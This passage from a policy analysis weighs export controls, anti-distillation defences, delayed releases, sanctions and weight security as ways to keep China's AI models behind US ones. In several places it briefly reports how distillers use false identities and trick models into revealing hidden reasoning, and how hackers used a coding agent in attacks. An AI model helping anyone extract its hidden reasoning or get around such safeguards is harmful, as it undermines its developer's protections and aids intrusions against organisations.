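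A lead can also be useful without a slowdown, for example in cyber defence. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. If Chinese models reach that level 9 to 11 months after Anthropic's partners got access, software companies have most of a year to fix what the model finds. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them, and that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as weak passwords or missing updates.

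A follower's models can be dangerous well before they catch up. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, trails the US models but completed one simulated network attack in ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A hostile group also may not need a Chinese model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding agent in a campaign against about thirty organisations. Controls that keep China six months behind offer little protection against either kind of attack, so they cannot replace better cyber defences.

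A lead might also help in negotiations, since the US could offer chips or model access in return for safety commitments. But the US would have to be willing to give up part of its lead, which is hard to reconcile with wanting the largest lead possible. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel on AI safety while China was about six months behind, but there is no evidence that the gap was the reason.

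### What closing off distillation would gain and cost

Estimates of how far China would lag without distillation vary. The Institute for Progress figure implies that the lag would double to about 13 months, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that it could almost double. The forecast attributed to DeepSeek's researchers was nine months. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* suggests that the US lead might be far larger than seven months without distillation. Its main evidence is that Chinese models have consistently trailed by a few months, as one would expect if developers copied each new US model. But the lag would also stay steady if both countries' compute and methods improved at the same rate, so it does not show how much copying contributed. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that distillation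 can improve models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress.

No defence will stop all distillation. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic says its new safeguards have sharply cut collection, but even so it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that when a coding agent edits files and runs tests on the customer's own computer, its actions stay visible. A distiller can check the resulting code automatically and train on the steps that worked, without seeing any reasoning. Hiding reasoning therefore protects mathematics better than programming, the field in which Chinese developers seem to have copied the most.

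Hindustan Times reports that these defences could cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue. The company now charges for requests that Claude refuses on suspicion of distillation. This makes failed attempts more expensive, but it could also penalise honest customers flagged by mistake.

In June 2026 Anthropic also built hidden limits into Fable 5 to make it less useful for developing rival models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Because the limits were hidden, no customer could be sure of being unaffected. Researchers objected, and Willison reported a day later that Anthropic had apologised and said users should be able to see its safeguards.

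Delaying the release of new models could limit distillation more reliably. ChinaTalk estimates that if US developers held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new material to learn from. The gap between public models might then barely change, while the gap between each country's best models stayed the same or grew. But paying customers would have to wait too. In the June 2026 suspension, allied governments and businesses lost access without notice or any contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allied countries keep open-weight models as a fallback. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so US controls on access could push allies towards them.

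### Lambert and the case for enforcement

Nathan Lambert's *The distillation panic* (Interconnects, May 2026) objects to the term "distillation attacks". He agrees that providers should stop developers from using false identities or tricking a model into revealing hidden reasoning, but would call these practices jailbreaking or abuse. He adds that US companies distil too. Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open models, and Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models.

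Lambert also thinks a broad rule would be hard to apply. A developer might use GPT to generate examples for a small model that turns PDFs into text, use that model to produce a large dataset, and then train a new model on it. It is unclear whether the final model counts as distilled from GPT.

Lambert mainly fears that Congress or the White House will make it legally risky to use Chinese open-weight models because their developers distilled US ones. American academics and small companies would suffer most, since they depend on these models and have no immediate substitute. He estimates that replacements would take at least six months to build and gain users, and many researchers would have moved to closed platforms or other subjects by then. He expects Chinese companies to keep distilling regardless of the law.

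Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for tougher enforcement. Like IAPS, it doubts that detection without penalties will deter distillers. It proposes that the US start with export restrictions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then add targeted sanctions on the people and resellers involved, and freeze the companies' assets only if they continue distilling. At each stage, Washington would state what the companies must do to have the penalties lifted.

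The article appeared before US providers tightened their defences in September 2026. Distillers have collected far less data since then, which weakens the article's claim that private defences are insufficient, though it could still prove right if distillers adapt. Penalties would also come too late to undo past gains. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a US model's skills, others can distil that developer's model freely. Companies can also evade export restrictions. Just Security reports that some listed Chinese technology companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

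Lambert and Just Security both object mainly to fraud and the evasion of access limits, but they differ on how far the penalties should reach. Just Security accepts that the later stages of its proposal would disrupt businesses and governments that already use Chinese AI, and that China might respond by restricting critical minerals. Sanctions on resellers and on the people who run fake accounts would avoid much of the harm that Lambert fears. If Congress also stated clearly that Americans may keep using open weights they have already downloaded, it could punish the fraud without cutting off researchers.

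### Protecting weights and secrets first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for stronger security in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI companies were barely protecting their secrets and that stolen methods were the most likely way for China to stay competitive. He wanted the US to have a comfortable lead so that it could use some of that time to make advanced AI safe.

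Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also want developers to secure their weights, but in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they worry more about terrorists and other rogue groups getting them. They oppose a secret US race to superintelligence because they expect rival powers to sabotage any project that threatens to dominate them. They hope the threat of sabotage will deter every country from trying. This only works if countries can see roughly what their rivals are building, which the isolated networks and strict secrecy of RAND's level 5 would make harder.

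The public evidence since 2024 does not support Aschenbrenner's prediction about theft. Chinese developers have stayed competitive, but apparently more through distillation and published methods than through stolen secrets. Better security would therefore probably do little to increase the current lag.

Weight security is more valuable as insurance. A stolen frontier model would eliminate China's lag for a time, and the effect could last longer if the model could automate research. Security at the lower levels also has few side effects, since it does not take models away from allies, customers or academics. Weights are therefore a better first target for stricter protection than published research, even though nobody has confirmed a theft.

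The case for secrecy about methods is weaker, because secrecy slows the leader's research and because know-how flows both ways. Excluding Chinese researchers could be especially harmful, because the US would risk losing many people who contribute to its lead in order to stop the few who might take secrets home. Qian reports that researchers from China made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the US in 2025, and that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers working at US institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025.

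Chinese critics see much of this as political. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that US companies present a widely accepted technique as intellectual property theft and a threat to national security. If Chinese developers believe that Washington will restrict them whatever they do, they have little reason to stop distilling. This supports Just Security's proposal that the US say in advance how companies can get penalties lifted, though it would then have to lift them as promised.

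### What each control can slow

The effects in months below come from the rough estimates above. They overlap, so adding them together would exaggerate the total.

| Control | Distillation | Theft of weights | Spread of know-how | Likely size of the effect | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales and rentals | Less compute to train the student and for later reinforcement learning | Fewer copies of a stolen model | Fewer experiments and less use of methods that need scale | About three months of extra lag each time the follower's compute halves | Lost sales, harm to data centres abroad, a stronger push for Chinese chips |
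| Account checks, detection and hidden reasoning | Direct effect, but weaker for coding | None | Little | 90–99% less data collected, according to Anthropic; perhaps three to seven months of extra lag if distillation stopped completely | 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue, worse service for some honest users |
| Delayed or limited release | Later access to each new teacher | None | Rivals learn later that an approach works | ChinaTalk estimates a loss of about six months of fresh material for a six-month delay | Lost revenue, less access for customers and allies |
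| Sanctions and export restrictions on distillers | Possible deterrent, but past gains remain | Possible deterrent for companies, less so for intelligence agencies | Little | Unknown | Disruption for users of Chinese models, possible Chinese limits on minerals |
| Stronger security for weights | None while the model remains on sale | Direct effect | Little | No measurable effect so far; could prevent the sudden loss of the whole lead | Modest at lower levels; slower research and strict rules for staff at higher ones |
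| Secrecy, limits on publication and hiring rules | None | Fewer insiders with access | A delay of weeks to years for each method | Unknown, and could be negative if the leader's own research slows | Less open science, loss of foreign talent, slower progress for the leader |
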